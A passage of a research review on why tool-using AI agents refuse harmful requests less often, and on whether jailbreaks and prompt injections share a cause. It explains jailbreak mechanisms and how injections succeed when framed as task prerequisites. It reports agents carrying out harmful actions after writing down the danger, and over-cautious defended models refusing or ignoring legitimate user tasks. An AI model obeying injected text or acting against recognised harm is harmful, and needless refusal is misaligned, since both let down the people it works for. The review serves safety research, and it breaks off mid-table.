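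Many of the requests in this benchmark are wrong because the user lacks permission, as with the patient's record. They resemble the employee who asks for salary records more than the user who wants a weapon recipe. This does not invalidate the comparison between chat and tools, because the requester is the same in both. A more serious problem is that only the tool prompts mention tools, so the wording changed along with the kind of output.

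### Making tools visible

Rodríguez and colleagues separated these changes in eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the text of each harmful request the same and changed the surrounding context step by step. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models.

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
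| System prompt describes an agent, but no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 92.1% |
| Tools visible, instruction to answer in prose | 39.5% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tools visible, instruction to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 67.3% |

Describing the model as an agent had no consistent effect on refusal. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for prose. However, the scoring method changed at the same step, from a judge model to a check for the harmful tool call, which may explain some of the drop.

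*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) avoids this problem because the harmful output is always a written answer and the same judge scores every condition. The study put harmful questions about images to 11 models that process both images and text, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The rate of failed refusals was higher with tools for all 11, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The increase was almost as large when the prompts were cut down to brief instructions. Tools can therefore weaken refusal even when the output is still text, although the effect is much smaller than in the table above.

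The content of the tool results hardly mattered. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time, compared with 34.0% with the real tool. They suggest that the harmful request has less influence as tool results accumulate. Failures were more common with more tool calls, but models may also call more tools when they are already likely to answer. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which is stronger evidence, though such a reminder might also help a model that has no tools.

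A tool's output can have a much larger effect when it concerns the harmful subject. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), by the team behind *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured the probability that two Qwen models would begin their reply with a refusal. After the models read a relevant web page that opposed the harmful activity, this probability fell from 83% to 18% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 30% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Replacing the words in the page that named the harmful subject reversed most of the drop, raising the probabilities to 65% and 81%.

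All 50 requests had already shown the effect, so drops this large are not typical. But the drops show that outside text can weaken a refusal without giving the model a command, and so without confusing it about whose instructions to follow.

### The refusal signal when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the gap in the activations of their five models. They computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, and measured how far activations lay along it just before the model answered. With tools present, this refusal activation was lower in four of the models and showed no clear change in the fifth, Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86.

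One experiment tested whether the lower signal caused the unsafe calls by resetting it in each run to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model stopped using tools rather than making a safer call. Of the calls the altered models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

Pushing harder along the direction caused similar problems. In Mistral 7B, a mild push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing tool use on harmless ones. A push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of harmless calls.

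Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction only partly explains the gap, but their directions may have been too poor to settle this. Removing the direction in chat should make a model refuse less, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Only Command R's direction passed the test that Arditi and colleagues used to exclude directions that disturb harmless replies. A better direction might prevent more unsafe calls. The results for Llama are also hard to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention ranged from 29% to 61% across the experiments.

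Rodríguez and colleagues found that models still represent harm when they have tools. A harm direction computed from chats distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, most models refused nearly all harmful requests, including those that scored low on this direction, but with tools they tended to refuse only when the score was much higher.

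In seven of the models, the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting also contributed less in the other. This suggests that tools change both how a model computes harm and how it turns a harm signal into a refusal. The threshold comparison is less certain, though, because adding tools shifts activations in many directions, so the same score may not represent the same degree of perceived harm.

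An agent's refusal may also have to overcome a habit of calling tools, which a chatbot does not have. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this habit on ordinary tasks, mainly in Qwen3-8B. They changed a single verb in coding requests, for example from "write" to "discuss", so that the model replied in text instead of calling a tool. They then computed the average difference in activations between the two versions, which they used as a tool-call vector. Adding this vector made the model call tools after "discuss", and subtracting it stopped the calls after "write".

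The text describing the tools and their format made calling a tool the default. With neutral verbs, the average probability of a call was 0.85, and verbs like "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. None of these tasks was harmful, but if the same default applies to harmful requests, a model would need a stronger refusal signal to stop an action than to decline in conversation. This fits the higher threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues observed.

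The relation between the two signals also varies by model. Nawal and colleagues pushed activations along a refusal direction computed without tools and compared the effect with a random direction's. Harmful tool calls fell by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo 12B but rose by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Training a model to refuse in words

Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse in text changes what it does with tools. If written refusals and tool calls were fully separate, this training would not affect tool use. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. The training included no tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test.

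Training models to refuse in conversation reduced harmful tool calls by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 8B and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using it. The other four models became worse at using the tool. Two stopped calling it for harmless requests, one repeated tool-call tokens, and one made about a fifth fewer harmless calls. The researchers trained each model only once, and the tool could only read pages. Still, the results from the first three models show that learning to refuse in words can change actions.

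This limits an explanation from Cartagena and Teixeira, who suggest that text and tool calls pass through partly separate pathways and that safety training has mainly shaped the one for text. The separation can only be partial, because text training did reach tool calls in some models. In their benchmark, safety prompts also reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

Training a model to act as an agent may weaken its refusals. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models on harmless agent tasks made them refuse harmful tasks less often and complete more of them. On one coding benchmark, the refusal rate fell by 17% and the rate of harmful completions rose by 28%. After training, the models assigned higher probability to starting a response with words that begin a task.

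Refusal in chat and refusal in action can also improve separately in commercial models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 handles harmful requests in conversation about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but refuses malicious requests much more reliably when acting as a coding agent. It also refuses more legitimate coding requests.

### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

In the studies so far, a model could have recognised the harm from the user's request alone. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has 600 scenarios in which the request alone does not reveal the harm. In one, the user asks the agent to handle a request to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another shows that the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither screen is alarming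 alone, so the agent has to combine them to recognise the danger.

General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, they completed it in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they completed fewer tasks overall. Three of their five configurations finished only 24% to 66% of the matching harmless tasks.

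Zhou and colleagues tested whether the agents had failed to see the danger by showing some of the models the same pages and asking whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned in writing answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, but for only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Yet as agents they had carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and when asked about the ones they had carried out, they answered "stop" for 81% to 89%. Without written reasoning, the models judged much less accurately, so their failures often began with not recognizing the danger.

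A direct question draws attention to the danger, so a correct answer does not prove that the agent had recognised it while working. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the agent wrote down the conflict before it confirmed the booking. In one of these runs, it noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then booked the scan.

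The effect of the same warning also depended far more on where the agent read it than on who had written it. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without written reasoning, the harm rate was 7.6% when the user gave the warning, 14.4% when the user quoted it from the person requesting the booking, and 58.3% when it appeared only in that person's email.

This weakness also appears outside safety. Zhou and colleagues replaced the health limits with spending limits or similar restrictions. When these appeared only on screen, the same DeepSeek model broke them in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it. Agents seem to generally have difficulty acting on facts they read during a task.

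### What this means for tests of injection

Ye and colleagues pointed out that an agent may reject a harmful injected command because of its source or because of its content. Suppose an agent fails to recognise the source of half of such commands, and its chance of refusing harmful content doesn't depend on whether it recognises the source. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 5.9% of harmful requests in chat and 90.4% when told to act with tools. At those rates, injected commands would succeed about 0.5 × 0.059 = 3% of the time in chat and 0.5 × 0.904 = 45% of the time with tools. The attack success rate would rise fifteenfold with no change in the agent's ability to recognise the source of a command.

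Real agents will not fit this calculation exactly, because the two judgements may influence each other. But it shows why comparing a chatbot's refusals with an agent's response to injections reveals little about how the agent treats a command's source. A better baseline is the same agent, with the same tools, receiving the same command from its own user. If the agent refuses the user but obeys the web page, something about the injection has prevented the refusal. If it obeys both, it has failed to treat the source as a reason to stop, and its tendency to refuse the command itself was also too weak to stop it.

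Dong and colleagues observed agents that recognised an injection and obeyed it anyway. A weak link between judgement and action may also explain some of these cases. The agents in SEAM similarly recognised dangers that no attacker had planted and went ahead anyway. This makes it less likely that such lapses require a special fault in how models handle authority, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

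Weak refusal of harmful requests cannot explain why an agent obeys a stranger's command to do something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email. That failure has to involve how the agent treats the source of the command or the limits of the user's task.

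## Do both failures come from training models to follow instructions?

An agent that forwards an inbox on a stranger's orders and a chatbot that gives a weapon recipe in a role-play have both followed instructions in their input. Training models to follow instructions rewards this behavior, so they may comply with a disguised harmful request and a stranger's command for the same reason. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of injections that make agents leak data, argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out an injected command exactly as written.

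That is an argument rather than a measured result, but researchers can test it. If it is right, models that are better at following instructions should be more vulnerable to prompt injection. The argument also has to explain why jailbreaks work, because refusal training is supposed to stop models from complying with harmful requests.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Some jailbreaks, for example, impose harmless-looking rules on the form of the answer, and an ordinary refusal would break them. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to follow these rules. Once it has begun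 a cooperative reply, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

Suppose, for example, that instruction training adds 3 points to answering a harmful request and safety training adds 5 points to refusing it, so the model refuses. If the request also sets conditions on the form of the answer, and these add another 3 points to answering, the total is 6 against 5 and the model answers, even though it may still classify the request as harmful.

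Injection looks different at first because it involves only one objective, following instructions. Suppose a user asks an email assistant for a summary, and the email contains a command to forward the inbox. If the developer has never taught the model to rank its sources, it has no rule for choosing between the two instructions. Each gets 3 points, and something minor, such as position, may decide which one the model follows.

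Competing objectives appear once the developer trains the model to ignore commands in emails. Suppose this training puts 5 points against forwarding. If an attacker presents the forwarding as a step that the summary requires, the user's own request adds 3 points to the command's 3, and the total is again 6 against 5. In tests on *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal, GPT-5 often treated injected commands as prerequisites of the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

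Wei and colleagues call their second cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from web pages how to read an encoding, and also learn to follow instructions written in it, while its refusal training contained only plain language. It then answers encoded harmful requests because it never learned to refuse them.

The equivalent for injection is a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages but follows one in a build log. Results for commercial models fit this description. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of cases on AgentDojo, where it worked as an agent, but in 52.6% on SEP, a set of text tasks with ordinary instructions planted in the data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. Part of the gap comes from scoring,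 since SEP counts a success if any of six versions of an attack works. Still, both models seem to have learned caution in agent tasks that they don't apply to text tasks.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to build new jailbreaks. These worked on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried against models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. When they reversed the instructions about the form of the answer, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and caveats, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, which shows that the content of the added instructions mattered and not just the extra text.

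An attack can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, but the measurements by Chua and colleagues also fit the theory. Persona jailbreaks left the harmfulness signal high, as expected if another objective outweighed safety. Requests hidden in computer code lowered the signal, as would happen if safety training had never covered requests in that form.

Both causes therefore apply to both failures, but the missing training examples differ, so the failures may need separate corrections. Teaching a model to refuse encoded requests for weapons, for example, gives it no practice at ignoring a harmless command in a build log.

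### Are better instruction followers easier to inject?

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports early evidence for the prediction from a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, the prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, and the last sentence contained a command. The smallest models could not do the task. Performance improved with training computation up to about 10²¹ operations, then fell in every series tested, apparently because the models had begun to follow the command. Among the largest models, the worst results came from series that developers had fine-tuned to be helpful.

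The contest measured loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct continuation. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the loss rises from 3.0 to 4.6, although the model would probably have obeyed the command in both cases. Some of the decline may therefore reflect growing confidence in a wrong answer rather than more frequent obedience. The task also put everything in one block of text, without the role tags that chat models now use.

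Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, found no such pattern among eight models of that year. Each model had to answer a user's question from a search result in which the researchers had planted a second question. The planted question was harmless, so a model could not resist it by detecting harm. If A is the model's accuracy on the user's question and B its accuracy on the planted one, their score is

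A / (A + B)

A model that answers the user's question correctly 60% of the time and the planted one 20% of the time scores 0.75.

The two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, were the most robust. Among the open models, Llama 2 70B scored highest on a standard test of instruction following, with 92.7%, but was less robust than some smaller models. Zephyr 7B scored 90.6% and was the least robust of all, while Alpaca 7B, which scored only 26.5%, was also among the least robust. Neither size nor skill at following instructions reliably predicted robustness.

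Chen and colleagues compared more similar models: three Llama models without added defences. The best instruction follower, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. One of the other two, Llama 3.1 70B, is the same size, so size alone cannot explain the result. The researchers would have preferred to train models of several sizes identically but could not afford to. They call their comparison a proxy that assumes Meta trained the three models in similar ways.

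Attack success also depends on whether a model can do what the attacker wants. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, planted instructions in documents that models were using to write questions and answers. When a planted instruction conflicted with a requested summary, Qwen3 models followed it in 26% of cases at 1.7 billion parameters, 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion. The smallest model kept to its task mainly because it could not carry out the competing instruction. The rate rose this steeply for only one of the five types of request, and it did not rise steadily with size for an instruction to use a particular data format.

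A model's inability to complete tasks may explain other results that seem to support the prediction. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, injections on AgentDojo succeeded 3.4% of the time against an undefended Qwen3 4B and 26.7% of the time against Qwen3.6 27B. But the smaller model also completed only 43.3% of its users' tasks, compared with 89.7% for the larger one, so it may have tried to follow some injections but failed to complete the attacker's task, such as sending an email.

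The most direct evidence against a necessary link is that training can make a model much better at resisting planted instructions without making it worse at following its user's. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train a model to prefer replies that ignore instructions planted in the data it is given. Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of one set of fixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 95.7% to 0.5%, while the model's score on a test of instruction following barely changed, from 44.2% to 44.7%.

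Adaptive attacks qualify this result. When attackers could use the model's internals to refine their text, they succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended model and 98.1% of the time against the undefended one. The training made the model less likely to obey planted text, but these attackers could still often get it to obey.

### The March 2026 competition and INFUSE

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reports the largest test of how capability relates to injection vulnerability, a public competition covering 13 models, mostly from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (8.5%).

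The organisers compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack, the opposite of the prediction. But capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and with 13 models a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

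Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation in INFUSE (October 2026), this time with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without defences, attack success rates averaged 19.6% and had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, so it is weak evidence of how well that model resists attacks.

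Neither result directly refutes the prediction, which concerns following instructions, because a model may know a great deal of science and still follow instructions loosely. INFUSE also found that models that took more steps on the same tasks without an attack were more vulnerable (correlation about 0.50), although a given model's longer runs were not more vulnerable than its shorter ones. The way a model works may therefore matter as well as its knowledge, but this correlation does not show that longer runs cause the failures.

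Comparisons within one family of models point in both directions:

| Test | Models, from smaller to larger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.5% |
| Terminal tasks | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9%, 22.0% |
| Terminal tasks | Gemma 3 12B, 27B | 18.7%, 13.8% |
| Terminal tasks | Qwen2.5 14B, 32B | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| Terminal tasks | GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 | 8.4%, 26.3% |
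| Planted instruction against a summary | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 32B | 26%, 74%, 95% |

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because some companies train their models more than others to resist injection. Suppose that without such training, injections succeed 20% of the time against a small model and 40% against a large one. Company A sells the small model as it is, while Company B trains the large one until injections succeed only 2% of the time. Anyone who compares 20% with 2% will conclude that capability protects a model, although in this example it doubles the risk for models without the training.

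Commercial systems may also include filters outside the model, so Chen and colleagues treat their figures for GPT-5 and Gemini as reference points, not as evidence that one underlying model is more secure than another. Even the falling rates in the Claude family do not isolate the effect of capability, because a company may give its largest model more safety training, or the same training may work better on a larger model.

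Changes between versions suggest that training matters a great deal. When the competition's organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.6 27B was fairly easy to inject on AgentDojo. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defensive training, describes the later Qwen3.8 27B as having low attack success rates there before the researchers added any defence. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference, but the studies may have used different attacks.

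The replays also contain the competition's best evidence that models share a weakness. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that the attacks which transfer may exploit weaknesses in instruction following that many models have in common. Such weaknesses would be a common cause of successful injections in different models. The competition did not test jailbreaks, so it cannot show that they have the same cause.

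### Before instruction training

If instruction training makes models vulnerable to prompt injection, models without it should be harder to attack this way. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It used models trained for particular tasks without general instruction tuning, and attack success was up to 90% lower than for GPT-3.5. This supports the common-cause argument, although GPT-3.5 differs from those models in many other ways.

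Yet the models without instruction tuning still tended to obey phrases worded as commands. The study attributes this to pretraining on tutorials and programming forums, where commands are usually followed by their execution. The models that wrote the best text were also the most vulnerable to prompt injection. Similarly, results on the 2023 contest task worsened as models got larger, even in model series that had only been pretrained. Instruction training probably strengthens a tendency that models already have.

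The jailbreak half of the argument has less evidence. Most of it comes from *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, which found that fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks can weaken refusal. Wei and colleagues also expected jailbreaks to keep working on larger models, because scale does not remove a conflict between objectives and may widen the range of inputs that a model can interpret but its safety training does not cover. No experiment has yet varied the amount of instruction training in one base model and measured both failures.

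### Two kinds of excessive caution

Overcorrecting each failure causes a different error. A model that is too cautious about content refuses to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, because it misjudges the harm in a request the user is entitled to make. An agent that is too cautious about where instructions come from reads the set-up steps in a project file at its user's request and then ignores them, because it misjudges what the user authorised. It can make this mistake even when nothing in the file looks harmful.

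Over-refusal helps explain why competing objectives are hard to remove. To keep a model useful, developers penalise it for refusing harmless requests, and Wei and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks exploit this pressure not to refuse. Recent results differ on whether the trade-off between safety and usefulness is unavoidable. Over-refusal rose when Claude Sonnet 5 handled coding requests more strictly, but it did not rise with the training by Chua and colleagues.

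An agent that is too cautious about where instructions come from can become nearly useless. The original SecAlign cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. Chen and colleagues traced much of this drop to training examples that always put the planted instructions at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, and in many agent prompts the last instruction is the user's own. In one case, a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

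Placing about half the planted instructions at the start of the data, with the defence otherwise unchanged, raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. The 15.5% result is also a case of mismatched generalisation, but here the defence generalised too far instead of not far enough. The 84.5% rate is higher than the undefended model's, but only Llama 3.3 70B showed this gain. Three other models lost between 1 and 2.1 percentage points.

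Models that better recognize where instructions come from can even be more useful. Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase sentences that contained commands without carrying out the commands. The undefended Llama model did this correctly 19.8% of the time, and the version trained with Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. A model can succeed at this task by treating all such sentences as data, so the results do not show what happens when the user wants some of the commands obeyed.

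Some defences assume that documents generally contain no instructions. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells a model to follow any instruction in a document, finds the words that receive the most attention as the model begins to do so, and deletes them before the real task starts. The more strongly a planted command influences the model, the easier it is to find. But if a document contains a set-up step that the user wants followed, the method would presumably find and delete that too.

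Several studies from 2026 examined the harder case, in which some of the instructions an agent encounters help with the user's task and others are irrelevant. *No More, No Less* (2026) gave agents in a terminal both kinds and tested six existing defences against prompt injection. Defences that only marked outside text or reminded the agent of its task preserved more useful behaviour, but they did less to stop the agent from following irrelevant instructions. Separating outside text from the user's instructions more strictly prevents more useful work, as Shilov and colleagues found when they tested their attention gates on AgentDyn.

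*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) shows why a fixed rule about documents cannot solve this. The study gave agents emails that claimed authority to request actions. Some users had allowed the agent only to read, while others had allowed it to act, so the right response to the same email could differ between users. Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 distinguished emails that differed in a single clause with an AUROC of 0.59, close to guessing. The missing information was what the user had delegated, and treating the email's wording with more suspicion could not supply it.

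The effect of defenses on users' tasks also varies by model. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about injection to the prompts of five models and tested them on tasks chosen because they were easy to attack. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of users' tasks completed fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, perhaps because attacks had been diverting that model from those tasks.

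### How much a shared cause explains

The training results do not fit the explanation that both failures come from a single readiness to comply. Under that explanation, developers could reduce both failures by making the model less compliant, which would also make it less helpful in general. Chen and colleagues planted instructions that the model would have carried out for its user, so it learned to be cautious about where an instruction came from without any practice at refusing harmful content. It still followed its user's instructions about as well as before.

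It is plausible, but not established, that both failures come from training models to follow instructions. A model needs some ability to follow instructions before a jailbreak or a prompt injection can work, and training that rewards compliance probably makes both easier. But models need the same ability for nearly every useful task, so it explains little about which attacks succeed or why equally capable models differ so much in vulnerability. Developers also teach models exceptions to following instructions, and more specific causes lie there. For jailbreaks, these exceptions concern what a user may ask for, and for injections, they concern whose instructions count in a given task.

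## Does a defence against one failure protect against the other?

Training a model to ignore a stranger's command in an email may also make it better at refusing a user who asks for a weapon recipe, even without training on such requests, if both skills depend on the same ability. A few teams have trained models against one failure and measured both. They mostly report improvements in both, but the improvements have several possible explanations.

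### The original instruction-hierarchy training

The details of a 2024 test by Wallace and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not internalise the instruction hierarchy they trained it to follow. They took its better resistance to jailbreaks as a sign that it had, because they had left jailbreaks out of the training.

The researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. A model that strictly obeyed the ranking should have been more willing to follow a jailbreak there than in a user's message, so obeying the ranking can't explain why the trained model refused more often.

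A better explanation is that the model probably learned, at least in part, to refuse prompts written in a familiar jailbreak style. Some of its training examples showed a user ordering the model to take on a persona without restrictions, a common jailbreak technique, and the correct response was to refuse. The trained model also did worse than a comparison model on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

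The training carried over more naturally to injected commands returned by tools other than a web browser, which the researchers had left out of training. The model had already been trained to ignore commands in web pages, so it only had to do the same with commands from other tools.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI repeated the experiment in March 2026 with a newer model and better controls. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, started by defining exactly what a model should do when instructions conflict. Each instruction limits the set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that satisfies the i-th role's instructions, counting down from the highest rank. Then

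Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if those two sets have any response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message requires an answer in English, the user wants fewer than 50 words, and a web page contains an instruction to write in French. B₁ is the set of English answers. Some of these have fewer than 50 words, so B₂ is the set of those that do. None of the answers in B₂ is in French, so the model ignores the web page's instruction and B₃ is the same as B₂.

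The rule does not stop a jailbreak in a chat without a system message. There, a request for a weapon recipe conflicts with no higher-ranking instruction, so under this rule alone the model should answer it.

Injections expose a different gap when the injected command is compatible with the user's request. Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox. The assistant can do both, so the sets overlap, and on a literal reading it should also forward the inbox. Blocking the command requires reading the user's request as permitting only a summary.

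Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses instead of giving it responses to copy. The tasks were simple enough that a model would fail mainly by following the wrong instruction. A high-ranking message might require a particular word or data format, or forbid the model to reveal a PIN, while a lower-ranking message was designed to make the model violate that requirement. Some tasks combined up to six requirements.

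A short program graded every response. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because a program can't objectively decide whether an answer is harmful. Another model wrote the conflicting messages, tested each one on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. A separate group of tasks used harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and GPT-5-Mini failed these if it refused.

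| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the higher-ranking instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resisted injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Won comparisons with the older model o1 in ordinary chats | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Training eliminated every failure on the internal security test but only about a quarter of the failures on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that includes injections. The internal test is a fixed set of attacks that try to make an agent take harmful actions, such as sending malicious emails, so the model could have resisted some of them by recognising the harm.

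The last two rows show that the trained model gave somewhat less appealing answers in ordinary chats, but its scores on difficult science and mathematics questions did not fall.

### What the written safety policy changes

Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the trained model's system prompt when they measured the fall in unsafe behaviour. They wrote a separate policy for each category of forbidden content, such as harassment or personal data, and obtained the same improvement with one general policy. Although the training data contained no jailbreaks, the presence of a policy makes the fall weaker evidence than it seems that training about authority also improves content safety.

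With a policy like this, the model can refuse a harmful request because the system message has authority over the user. If the system message bans weapon recipes, B₁ contains only responses without them. No response in B₁ satisfies a user's request for such a recipe, so the model should ignore the request. The model still has to recognise that a disguised request falls under the ban, but it no longer has to rely on its training to know that weapon recipes are forbidden. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that the model became safer because it was better at resolving conflicts between a user and a policy.

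The trained model was safer than the original model given the same policy, so the improvement came from training and policy together rather than from the policy alone. The injection results needed no addition to the system message.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that two small models mostly kept refusing when instructed to, even after losing the internal directions behind their trained refusals. Hierarchy training might therefore make models more likely to obey a written ban without changing the trained refusals that most jailbreak research has studied. Testing the hierarchy-trained GPT-5-Mini on jailbreaks without any written policy would help settle this.

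Developers already use written instructions to repair content safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of its own chat service while it worked on a correction in training. A system prompt protects only the products that include it, whereas a trained refusal is present in every product that uses the model.

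Training can also build safety rules into the instruction hierarchy, where vendors' documents already place them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and treats violations near the top as more serious during training. One rule is that tool output must never override the platform's safety rules. This rule covers an injection that asks for forbidden content, since that request is both harmful and unauthorized.

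### More refusals can improve both scores

Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the harmless requests reworded to look forbidden.

| Training tasks | Followed the higher-ranking instruction | Avoided over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The second version scored higher on both authority and safety, but it refused many more harmless requests, and its helpfulness fell by 16 percentage points. The two higher scores alone therefore aren't enough to show that it is the better defence against both failures.

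The full training avoided most of this problem. On one test of harmless requests involving passwords, the model's score fell only from 91% to 90%. On harmless versions of the training tasks, its score rose from 79% to 100%. The password test is better evidence because the model had practised the other type of task, but neither result suggests that it had become generally less willing to help.

### Training against injection

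Chen and colleagues do not present Meta-SecAlign as a defence against jailbreaks. They assume that the user is trustworthy and state that their method can't stop an attack by a malicious user. Since the model wasn't trained to refuse harmful content, any improvement against jailbreaks would be evidence of transfer.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Know Thy Enemy* while evaluating their own method, InstruCoT, which trains a model to write out an analysis before it answers. In the analysis, the model lists every instruction in its input, judges whether each one violates the system prompt, and decides which to follow. The researchers compared InstruCoT with other defences on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

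The table gives the average share of attacks that the models resisted. Direct injections put the unwanted instruction in the user's message, and indirect ones put it in outside data. The last column covers 390 jailbreak prompts on 13 subjects.

| Defence | Direct injections | Indirect injections | Jailbreaks |
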